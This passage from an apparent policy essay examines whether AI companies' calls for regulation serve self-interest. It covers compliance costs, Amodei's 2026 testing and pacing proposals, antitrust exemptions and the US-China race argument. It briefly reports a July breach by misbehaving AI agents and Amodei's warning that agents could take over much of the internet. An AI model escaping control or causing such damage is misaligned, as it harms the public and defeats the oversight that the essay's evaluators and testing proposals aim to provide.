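In their 1983 theory of raising rivals' costs, the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed that a firm can profit from a rule that makes its own business more expensive. Suppose a rule adds $1 to the leading firm's cost per sale and $3 to its rivals'. If the rivals raise their prices by $3 to cover the cost, the leader can do the same and earn $2 more on every sale.

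Safety rules for AI can have a similar effect because much of the cost of complying is fixed. Testing a model for its ability to help build biological weapons takes about as much work whether the model has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Suppose tests, audits, lawyers and security staff cost $20 million a year. That is 0.04% of revenue for a company with $50 billion a year, roughly OpenAI's level, but 40% for a start-up with $50 million, which would probably go out of business.

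Legislators can remove most of this effect by exempting small companies. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes provisions that apply only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. The table shows how such a threshold would affect the $20 million bill.

| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | Cost with an exemption below $500 million |
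|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 40% | none |
| $200 million | 10% | none |
| $500 million | 4% | 4% |
| $5 billion | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| $50 billion | 0.04% | 0.04% |

The exemption lowers the highest cost any company faces from 40% or more of its revenue to 4%. Middle-sized developers still pay the largest share. A company with $500 million in revenue pays a share 100 times as large as one with $50 billion, and a company just below the exemption threshold has some reason to stay there.

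Lawfare reports that start-ups say these exemptions do not spare them. They may be right, since a hospital or a bank might demand the same test results from every supplier, whether or not the law does. A start-up that builds its product on a larger company's model may also pay for that company's compliance through higher prices.

A threshold based on revenue could also exempt a company such as Safe Superintelligence, which has raised billions of dollars and sells nothing, even if it built an extremely powerful model. Amodei's June proposal would instead cover any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. California already uses such a measure, 10^26 operations, to define a frontier developer. One of Nvidia's H100 chips performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, so reaching that threshold takes about 70 million hours of chip time, which costs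 about $140 million at $2 an hour. Few small companies will spend that much on one model, though more of them will exceed the threshold as chips get cheaper, unless legislators raise it.

The June proposal has a computing threshold that a ten-person start-up would be very unlikely to reach. The consultant Eric Miller doesn't mention it in *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), an opinion article in the Washington Examiner. He argues that only companies as rich as Anthropic could afford the tests and that a ten-person start-up could not cope with the paperwork. He compares the plan to letting makers of brand-name drugs design the approval process for generic ones.

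Miller's point about open models is much harder to answer. Anyone can download and alter an open model, often without paying, so these models hold down the prices that Anthropic and OpenAI can charge. Amodei wants the government to be able to block a dangerous model or reverse its release. Anthropic could withdraw a model from its own servers, but the developer of an open model cannot recall downloaded copies. Officials would therefore have good reason to be stricter with open models before release, even if they applied the same standard to everyone. The stricter treatment would bind a large company such as Meta as much as a small one, so no exemption based on size would prevent it. It could also be the right policy if the models are dangerous, so the commercial benefit to Anthropic does not show that the policy is wrong.

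Size thresholds also don't help large competitors that have not yet adopted the practices a rule requires. Karpf argues that Amodei consistently favours the regulation that would give Anthropic an advantage, because he wants the government to require the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Such a rule would cost Anthropic little but might be expensive for a less careful rival. But a company that thinks a practice is necessary will usually adopt it before asking for a law, so one would expect the same pattern from a sincere company.

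### What the companies asked for between 2023 and 2026

Two weeks after his Senate appearance in May 2023, Altman signed a statement with Amodei, Hassabis and many AI researchers. The statement was one sentence long and did not propose any rules. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

For the next three years, the two companies asked for less than the licensing agency Altman had proposed. In his June 2026 essay, Amodei says Anthropic had thought it was too early for detailed laws, because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take, and legislators might impose pointless requirements while missing the real dangers. The company supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that mainly require developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. OpenAI's position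 changed more. When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he said that requiring government approval before companies released powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead.

In June 2026 Amodei decided that disclosure was no longer enough. He proposed that a qualified outside body test every model above the computing threshold for four dangers:

- help with cyberattacks
- help with biological weapons
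- loss of human control over AI systems
- automated AI research that could make the other dangers worse

The government could block a model that failed, but only over these four dangers. The law would need protections against political favouritism. Companies would also have to protect their models from theft and report safety incidents promptly. Amodei compared this system to the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft. He added that much stricter rules might become necessary if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aeroplanes.

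By July, Altman and Hassabis had also published their own plans for outside testing. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* likened Hassabis's standards body to FINRA, through which American stockbrokers police themselves, and reported that the body's voluntary reviews could later become a condition of selling a model. It likened Altman's forum, which would offer access to American models and markets in return for compliance, to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Altman, Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella all publicly praised the Hassabis plan, which is unusual among such bitter rivals.

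Certification would be harder for start-ups than for these three companies, but Axios reported that all three plans targeted the small class of models powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. If the final rules covered only those models, most start-ups would never need certification. The burden would fall on the few companies trying to catch up with the leaders, the competitors the leaders have most reason to worry about.

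The timing of the companies' requests for regulation fits more than one explanation. A company that wants to burden its rivals would be expected to ask for licensing when it is ahead, as OpenAI did in 2023 and Anthropic in 2026. But OpenAI asked for regulation again in 2026, when it was no longer clearly ahead. By then the dangers were also more apparent. After the July breach, Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare, according to Axios.

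### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On September 12, 2026, Amodei went beyond testing and asked the whole industry to slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was OpenAI's July breach, which he saw as a warning to every company. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, behaving just as badly, could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

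He did not propose to stop training new models. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He argued that current models were worth studying closely, and that an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

Under the plan, each developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Democratic governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. According to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, Anthropic immediately committed to admitting evaluators and promised them desks, badges, company laptops and the right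 to publish their findings.

Amodei's competitors answered within hours. *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) reproduces a post in which Altman agreed and said that OpenAI would admit evaluators on the same terms. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." On September 21 OpenAI made its own call for international technical standards led by the United States, according to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026). This support weakens the view that Amodei simply wanted to raise his rivals' costs, because Altman and Musk run two of those rivals. It fits better with a shared interest among the largest companies, or with shared alarm. David Sacks, by contrast, objected that slowing down would help China.

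Above all, Karpf doubted that the evaluators would be independent. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors whom governments place inside banks. Karpf replied that bank supervision works because the law requires it and regulators can impose heavy fines. He also asked who would pay the evaluators. He argued that if they earned as much as Anthropic's staff, the money would have to come from people with a stake in the company, and that if they earned a fifth as much, they would soon apply for jobs there. He compared them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's misleading accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

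Amodei gave METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, as his example of a suitable evaluator. Karpf quoted the writer SE Gyges, who argued that METR was understaffed and "has no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion".

These are serious weaknesses in a voluntary scheme, but Amodei did not want it to stay voluntary. The September essay calls on governments to require the same of other frontier developers, and his June proposal would let the government block a release. Karpf's charge that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself therefore fits Anthropic's own commitment better than the laws Amodei asked for. Until such a law exists, the evaluators' main protection is the right to publish. Outsiders will learn how well that right protects them when an evaluator wants to publish something that could hurt the company's sales.

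Two months later, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed five principles for such a law, including mandatory testing, embedded evaluators and "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. By then, Anthropic had begun working with its evaluators.

### Permission to slow down together

A company that slows down alone may lose customers to those that do not, so each has reason to wait for the others. They could agree to slow down together, but American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, and a court might treat a pact to improve products more slowly the same way. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the mere risk of an investigation may deter companies from working together on safety even when the public would clearly benefit. An article in Lawfare made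 a similar case for clearer legal protection and quoted a leading developer's statement that it expected to slow down or pause if competitors verifiably did so too.

People who discuss "the antitrust exemption" may mean different permissions. According to Mills, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff put forward a bill in July 2026 that would let AI companies share information about threats. Senators had also tried that year to write a narrow exemption into the annual defence bill, as Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. According to Constantin, Amodei asked for a narrow waiver that would let competitors discuss safety and would only require governments to permit the talks. But limiting the rate of progress requires companies to reach an agreement as well as talk. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes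 a much broader request, which the administration called "moat-digging", for Congress and regulators to grant an exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

AI companies are unlikely to get rich by sharing information about an attack, but they might by agreeing on how fast to improve their models, because each could then spend less on computing power without falling behind the others. Such an agreement could also protect whichever company is ahead. If a rival's models are as good as the leader's were six months ago, and both companies then improve at half their former speed, the rival will need twelve months to reach the leader's current level. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". A rule that slowed only models above a certain level of ability could instead let the rival catch up, because the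 leader would reach the limit first.

Teachout argues that companies can share safety information without any exemption, and that if they were free to collude, they could form a cartel immune to the usual pressure of lawsuits. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse", though they too want a way for companies to discuss safety. The case for letting companies share warnings is much stronger than the case for letting them set the industry's speed in private. Congress could avoid such private agreements by setting any speed limit itself, since companies that obey a law do not need a deal with one another. Amodei's November principles move in this direction. Companies could still lobby over the limit, but lawmakers would also hear from other people.

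### Whether warnings distract from present harms

The remaining charge is that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm that AI does now, such as biased decisions, lost jobs and fake pornography. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line that *Big bang, low bar* quotes when discussing the dispute. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argues that warnings of extinction divert money and policy towards imaginary threats. Like O'Sullivan, he thinks they let the largest companies pose as guardians, and he adds that they lead the public to accept present harms as necessary to avoid worse ones.

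El Louadi's case rests partly on the claim that nobody had observed AI improving itself in a sustained way or pursuing aims of its own. That claim was easier to defend in November 2025 than a year later, after the July breach and the companies' reports that AI was helping to build its successors. But the distraction claim could still be true without it, because a real danger can also crowd out other concerns.

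Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings of catastrophe distract the public from AI's immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants; the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. The researchers preregistered the experiments, meaning that they recorded their hypotheses in advance and could not choose them to fit the results.

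The researchers randomly divided the participants into groups. One group read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read about its immediate harms and a third about its benefits, while a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times, so that the groups' reading would differ in subject but not in style. Participants then rated, among other things, whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

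The headlines about extinction raised participants' ratings of AI's capacity to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. But concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. Ratings of AI's capacity to cause those harms rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment, and a smaller rise in the third was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple hypotheses. In every group, people thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

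The evidence is mostly against the idea that reading about extinction makes people care less about bias or lost jobs, at least right after they have read a few headlines. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but after correction the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The third experiment, which was larger, found no such fall. Years of news coverage might have a different effect.

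The experiments also do not test what happens to lawmakers' attention. A survey respondent can give high ratings to both extinction and bias, because one rating does not limit the other. A committee has limited hearings, staff and days in session, so its members may have to neglect one subject to deal with another, even if they care about both. *Nature*'s editors and El Louadi are mostly worried about this kind of distraction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, finds that the Zurich results weigh against a simple distraction effect on individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The review also cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can obscure documented harms.

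Amodei's proposals give some support to both sides. The testing law he described in June would let the government block a model only for the four dangers on his list, which leaves out bias, copyright and fake pornography. If Congress spent a year on that law, it might feel that it had dealt with AI. But on the day he described the law, Anthropic also published a plan for workers who lose their jobs to AI and promised to spend money promoting it, which a company trying to keep present or near-term harms off the agenda would be unlikely to do. Cyberattacks, which are on the list, had also become a present harm by July.

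For *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, researchers at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin examined 100 news articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They counted 249 instances of what they classed as capture. Attempts to influence how people talk about regulation were among the most common, and the most frequent themes were that "regulation stifles innovation" and that rules are "red tape". A lawmaker who believes these claims will want fewer rules, which is nearly the opposite of the effect of a warning of catastrophe. Because the researchers were looking for capture, the count can't show how often companies behaved well, and it ends before the requests of 2026.

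## Who has used the race with China, and to ask for what

American AI companies that say regulation would slow them down often argue that it would also let China win a decisive contest, so the government should regulate them lightly or not at all. This is the usual form of the race argument, but people have also used the fear of losing to China to ask for defence contracts, public loans, power lines, and both tighter and looser limits on chip sales.

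The main history of the argument is *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), a paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. Liu retold much of it in an article for Transformer, which Hashim edits. The site's main funder, Coefficient Giving, has links to Anthropic. These matter more than usual here because the foundation, under its old name of Open Philanthropy, also funded some of the research institutes in the story. Liu nevertheless names Amodei as a key promoter of the idea of a race to AGI.

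### Beijing's plan and Altman's pitch

In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan for the country to become a world leader in AI by 2030. American defence and technology circles noticed at once. Booz Allen, a consultancy that earns most of its revenue from federal contracts, joined a Washington think tank in a sponsored article in The Atlantic that described the AI race with China as at least as important as the space race.

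That same year, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to keep up. OpenAI was then a young non-profit that depended on donations and had nothing to sell. One of the officials later concluded that the Chinese project "was just being used as a sales pitch". This is one person's judgement, made public years later, and is better evidence of how Altman's claim came across than of whether he believed it.

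### Against privacy and antitrust law

Mark Zuckerberg used competition with China to argue against restrictive regulation. In April 2018 he testified to the Senate about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users without their consent. He called Chinese technology companies "a real strategic and competitive threat" and warned that American companies would fall behind if the law restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition. Two years earlier, Facebook had still hoped to enter the Chinese market.

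A news photographer caught the notes Zuckerberg had brought with him. According to AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race*, they included an answer in case a senator proposed breaking up Facebook: a "break up strengthens Chinese companies". The notes match what he and his colleagues said in public, so they are not evidence that he disbelieved the China argument. They show that he prepared it for use against a specific threat to his company. The amplification version of the self-interest reading predicts this, but any competent witness would also prepare his best arguments.

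Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, made the same case in 2019. In 2021 the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook, made it in detail in a paper arguing that a group of antitrust bills in the House of Representatives would endanger national security. One bill would have restricted the largest platforms' acquisitions, and the CCIA objected that it would not bind their foreign rivals. Another would have required the platforms to share data and connect with other companies' services, and the CCIA warned that some of those companies might be foreign.

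Twelve former senior security officials then made a similar case in a letter. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations supported by or linked to large technology companies. In 2022 a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce used the argument against a federal privacy bill, saying it could hold American companies back in a global race with China to lead in AI.

None of these bills became law. They had plenty of other opponents, so nobody can say how much the talk of China contributed to their defeat. It did not persuade President Biden, whose 2021 order on competition said that tolerating monopolies at home was no answer to foreign ones. The AI Now Institute, which campaigns for stricter regulation of large technology companies, says the argument also described China inaccurately. In those years Beijing was fining Alibaba and Tencent under its own antitrust law and writing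 rules on personal data, so American companies were not competing with unregulated firms.

### Defence contracts and Schmidt's commission

Military suppliers used the race with China to ask for government spending. Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armed forces, has said that either America will own AI, or China and Russia will. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. In his January 2025 letter to Trump, he put the ratio at ten to one, counting only government spending on putting AI to use. Both companies won large Pentagon contracts. Palantir's were worth up to $10 billion, many times as much as Scale's.

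The most influential request came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body set up by Congress and chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Its commissioners included senior people from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, all of which sell computing services to the government. In its 2021 report, the commission warned that China's "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It asked for more federal money for AI research, a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's spending on AI, and closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial suppliers.

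The commissioners' employers stood to gain from all three, but the commission also wanted tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment, which would help a seller of cloud computing much less. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, well short of a fivefold increase, and the release of ChatGPT during that period gave the Pentagon a separate reason to ask for more.

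The commission closed in October 2021. Schmidt and its executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, immediately founded a private successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, modelled on a 1956 Rockefeller project about the Cold War. The new body warned that America was close to giving up its lead without noticing. It also described technology platforms as "tools of statecraft too powerful to ignore", a view which implies that a law that weakens Google would weaken the country too.

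### Securitisation

Scholars of international relations call this kind of argument securitisation. Ole Wæver introduced the term in the 1990s and developed the theory with Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). A speaker with some authority tells an audience that a threat endangers the survival of something it values. Securitisation succeeds only if the audience agrees and therefore accepts measures it would normally refuse, such as secrecy, emergency spending or exemptions from ordinary law.

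An analyst using securitisation theory looks at who is speaking, what they say is in danger, whom they have to convince, and which normal rule they want lifted. This doesn't establish whether the threat is real, since a government that warns of an actual invasion is securitising too.

On AI, politicians in both parties have largely agreed that China is a threat. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) collects examples from each. At the Senate hearing in May 2025 where Altman opposed requiring government approval for new models, the Republican Ted Cruz said that America "has to beat China in the AI race" and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". Biden had said much the same in his farewell address. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that there was an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you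 can get it done."

Citing the race with China does not always persuade lawmakers to suspend normal rules. American copyright law has survived, and senators can agree that China is a threat and still refuse the exemption a company wants. Much of what companies ask for is also ordinary. Industries have always wanted tax credits and faster permits, and a company that mentions China when requesting them is not asking to suspend any normal rule.

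### One race, two finish lines

Under Biden, the argument about a race with China became linked to AGI. In October 2022 his administration imposed broad export controls on advanced chips and the equipment for making them. WIRED traced the policy largely to a few officials, who came from research and government rather than from companies with products to protect. They included Jason Matheny, who had studied risks to human survival at Oxford, and Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, who became White House advisers.

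After ChatGPT appeared, some members of the administration came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to build it would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for lasting dominance over all rivals. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). Seven years earlier, Altman had told officials that China was running such a project.

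Amodei set out a strategy for this kind of race in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, drawing on a draft from the research organisation RAND. A coalition of democracies would build powerful AI quickly and keep the necessary chips from its rivals. It would then offer authoritarian countries a share of the economic benefits if they became democracies, while those that refused would face its superior armed forces. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, published a few months earlier, called for a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power plants for the same purpose.

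Anthropic's requests to the government follow from this view. In March 2025, Anthropic (2025) responded to the White House's call for comments on its planned AI Action Plan with proposals to "maintain and strengthen America's dominance", including tighter limits on chip exports. The company singled out the H20, a chip that Nvidia was selling in China, because it "can be used to train and run powerful models", according to Export Compliance Daily's *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls* (2025). In April, Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) called the controls essential to national security and prosperity. After the Action Plan came out in July, Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed much of it but said strict export controls were still needed.

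Nvidia also says it wants America to win, but it argues against export controls, which it has called "misguided". It says that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". David Sacks agreed while he ran White House AI policy. He thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own. The argument is that programmers who learn to write software for one company's chips are slow to switch, and each sale helps pay for the next design, so if Nvidia has to leave China, its customers there will turn to Huawei, which could then grow large enough to compete with Nvidia everywhere else.

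Each company has money at stake. When Washington began to require licences for H20 sales, Nvidia had to take a multibillion-dollar charge for unsold stock, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). If Nvidia sells fewer chips to China, Anthropic may face weaker competition from Chinese developers, whose models are often free to download, and may find it easier to get the enormous numbers of chips it needs.

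The two companies disagree partly about when AGI will come and how much it will matter. If it is two or three years away and the first country to build it gains a lasting lead, the chips that China lacks in those years could decide which country gets there first. It would hardly matter that the controls had also pushed Huawei to make better chips by 2035. If AGI is distant or brings no lasting lead, the controls take a large market from Nvidia and give Huawei a protected one, for a delay that China will eventually make up. Jensen Huang's remark in September 2026 that AGI had already arrived is consistent with Nvidia's position if he regards AGI as a product that many companies will sell, and not as the end of a race.

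By late 2025 the government had moved towards Nvidia's view. Phenomenal World (2025), a political economy magazine, wrote that the administration's priority was to export American chips, data storage and models around the world. It gave two reasons: American technology companies could make no further profit from the controls and were looking for customers abroad, and the controls were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, to approved buyers in China.

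Anthropic and Nvidia each ask for the policy that suits their business, as the amplification version of the self-interest reading would predict. But people who believe that AGI is near are more likely to work at Anthropic, and people who believe in selling American hardware to the world are more likely to work at Nvidia. Recruitment could therefore explain the match between belief and interest as easily as calculation could.

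### OpenAI's five requests

OpenAI answered the same White House invitation a week after Anthropic, and its submission is the most thorough statement of the race argument by any company. OpenAI begins by describing the Chinese Communist Party as "determined to overtake us by 2030", which makes the 2017 plan sound more aggressive than its stated aim of becoming a world leader. In the summary, OpenAI then connects each of its five groups of proposals to China.

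| What OpenAI asked for | How it brought in China | What OpenAI stood to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption of state laws on the security of frontier models, for companies that join a voluntary federal partnership | States can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones | Freedom from rules such as California's failed 2024 safety bill |
| Freedom to train on copyrighted work | Chinese developers will use the same material whatever the law says | A defence against the authors and publishers who were suing it |
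| Public finance and faster permits for data centres and power lines | Investors' money will otherwise go to projects that China backs | Cheaper and quicker construction |
| Export rules that open more countries to American AI and keep Chinese equipment out | China will press poorer countries to adopt its systems | More customers and fewer competitors |
| Faster government purchasing of AI | China has ambitious targets for AI in its civil service and armed forces | Federal contracts, including for models trained on classified data |

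The copyright request drew the most attention. Meyer (2025) put it in the headline of *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules*, along with the request about state laws. OpenAI wrote that if Chinese developers could use any data they liked and American companies had no fair-use right to copyrighted material, "the race for AI is effectively over". Fair use is an American legal doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent.

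Without fair use, however, a company could still pay for some of the data, and OpenAI had already signed licences with several large publishers. A rule that made it pay for more would raise its costs and might put some material out of reach, but whether that would lose a race with China depends on prices that the submission does not discuss.

On exports, OpenAI took something from both sides of the chip dispute. It proposed keeping strict controls on China, perhaps extending them to more kinds of chips, and removing limits on how much computing power friendlier countries could buy. It called the goal "winning diffusion", meaning getting as much of the world as possible to build on American AI. Borrowing terms from investors' presentations, it defined the total addressable market as the whole world apart from China and its few allies, and said the government's task was to win as many countries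 in that market as it could. OpenAI sells access to models and makes no money from chips, so this arrangement would give it most of the world's customers at little cost.

The request closest to securitisation was a smaller one, about environmental law. Federal agencies normally have to study the environmental effects of large projects before approving them. OpenAI suggested exemptions for AI infrastructure, "such as a national security waiver given the global competition for AI leadership". It was asking the government to lift a particular rule because of a threat from abroad. Most of OpenAI's other requests were typical of companies that build infrastructure.

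### The electron gap and the missile gap

In October 2025 OpenAI went back to the White House to ask for a target of 100 gigawatts of new generating capacity a year. Lehane (2025), the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote that China had added 429 gigawatts in 2024 and the United States only 51, and he urged the government to close this "electron gap."

To reach the target, he wanted tax credits for data centres and for makers of grid equipment and AI servers. He also asked for grants and loans to manufacturers, a national reserve of copper and other materials, and quicker environmental reviews. OpenAI's own data-centre programme, Stargate, was meant to reach 10 gigawatts in all. The national target was 100 gigawatts a year, so most of the new power would go to other users, but OpenAI badly needed the transformers, power lines and permits for Stargate.

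The name recalls the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when Americans believed they were losing an arms race that they were winning. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, officials and journalists warned that the Soviets would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles, far more than the United States. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. The Air Force, which would operate most of America's new long-range missiles, gave the highest estimates of the Soviet force. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave much lower ones.

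Satellite photographs settled the question in 1961. That September, the intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. Historians now put the number at about four, and the United States had dozens by then.

Some of the conditions that allowed that mistake also exist in AI. Outsiders know little about what the rival government is doing, and some of the people who supply the estimates will benefit if the numbers are alarming. AI may be even harder to judge than missiles were. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of what models can do are imprecise and often wrong. But anyone can download and try many of China's best models, which Americans could not do with Soviet missiles in 1959.

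Lehane's figures are also more solid than the missile estimates, because they describe power plants that already exist. The inference from electricity to AI is doubtful, since most of China's new plants will supply factories and homes, and a country short of advanced chips cannot make up for the shortage with electricity alone.

*Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviews the academic and policy literature and finds many ways to challenge the Cold War comparison. The missile gap does not show that rivalry with China is imaginary, because the Soviet Union was a dangerous opponent throughout, and by the early 1970s it did have more intercontinental missiles than the United States.

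### The argument in 2026

By 2026 people were invoking China to attack critics of the AI industry as well as to oppose bills. Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on Capitol Hill with two Chinese scientists and called for international cooperation on regulating AI. Doug Kelly, who runs the Meta-funded American Edge Project, responded that China was using propaganda to persuade Americans to stop building data centres and that lawmakers such as Sanders were "walking right into it". The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that the real threat to safety was letting any other nation set the global standard.

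Zuckerberg returned to the subject in August, eight years after his Senate testimony. Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay under his name, argues that companies should distribute superintelligence widely so that no single person, company or government controls it. Most of the essay is not about China, but on policy, Zuckerberg writes that even a two-month lead in AI is "incredibly valuable", and that delaying American models by a month could let foreign ones race ahead. He therefore opposes a fixed period of government review before release. He proposes instead that developers give the government early versions of their models during training, and lend it engineers to help fix weaknesses in important computer systems.

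His other requests also fit Meta's position in the market. He wants faster construction of data centres and power plants, and looser rules on training data, including freedom to use distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the output of another. Distillation is most useful to a company that is trying to catch up, as Meta was. He would keep the export controls on chips, which do not hurt Meta. But he opposes restricting Americans' access to foreign open models, although the best of them were Chinese. He thinks the answer is to make American ones better. OpenAI, which keeps its best models private, had wanted friendly countries to ban Chinese models that violate users' privacy or create security risks.

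To argue for faster construction, Zuckerberg claims that countries like China bring more than a gigawatt of nuclear capacity into service every other week. This is almost certainly wrong, because it would amount to at least 26 gigawatts a year, close to half of China's total nuclear capacity in 2025, more than three decades after its first reactor started up. Lehane's figures do show that China is building power plants of all kinds much faster than America, which supports Zuckerberg's argument without the exaggeration.

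In 2017 Altman had cited a Chinese project as a reason to give OpenAI billions of dollars, but he later recommended an agreement with China. On September 12, the day that Amodei called for a slowdown and Altman backed him, Fortune reported Altman as saying that Trump and Xi Jinping would both win the Nobel Peace Prize if they made a deal on AI development. Such a deal would also make it easier for OpenAI to slow down without losing ground to Chinese developers. Trump was less interested. Rendall and colleagues quote remarks from the same few days in which he said that America was leading China and would continue to do so, and declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

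## Whether the race with China is a good reason not to regulate

In August 2026 David Sacks, who had by then left the White House, used the race with China to argue against a regulatory agency for AI. He was replying to a long post on X in which Amodei defended Anthropic's support for regulation. Sacks said the agency would be "a DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He argued that models would wait in long queues until officials had tested and cleared them, and that this would "handicap the U.S. relative to China", which would not bind itself in the same way (Kahn, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, 2026).

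Long queues would be a good reason to design the agency carefully. To show that the government should leave AI developers alone, Sacks needs five premises:

1. China is racing for the same prize.
2. The American lead is small.
3. Regulation would cost much of that lead.
4. Losing the lead would be very harmful.
5. No agreement or other measure would do better.

The argument that regulation would make America lose a race with China holds only if all its assumptions are true. For example, if America has a large lead, it could slow down somewhat and still stay ahead, and if China is not racing, America is unlikely to lose to it.

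In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that an extra month of speed does more for national security than any oversight could. He says this belief rests on three assumptions: that a lead will last, that rules cause serious delay, and that arriving first adds more security than rushing takes away. He rejects all three, though his evidence on delay is weaker than his evidence on how long leads last.

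### What China is racing for

Chinese leaders describe AI as a contest. In 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China must take the high ground in core AI technologies, and in April 2025 he urged officials to master advanced chips and basic software. Some Chinese companies have the same ambitions as American ones. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said its goal is AGI. Eddie Wu, who runs Alibaba, said in September 2025 that AGI would be only a starting point and the ultimate goal was superintelligence.

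The Chinese government's plans are mostly about putting AI to use. The State Council's "AI+" plan of August 2025 set targets for adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The Communist Party's recommendations for the five-year plan that began in 2026 extend AI+ across the economy and call for a leading position in industrial applications. Neither document sets a date for building AGI.

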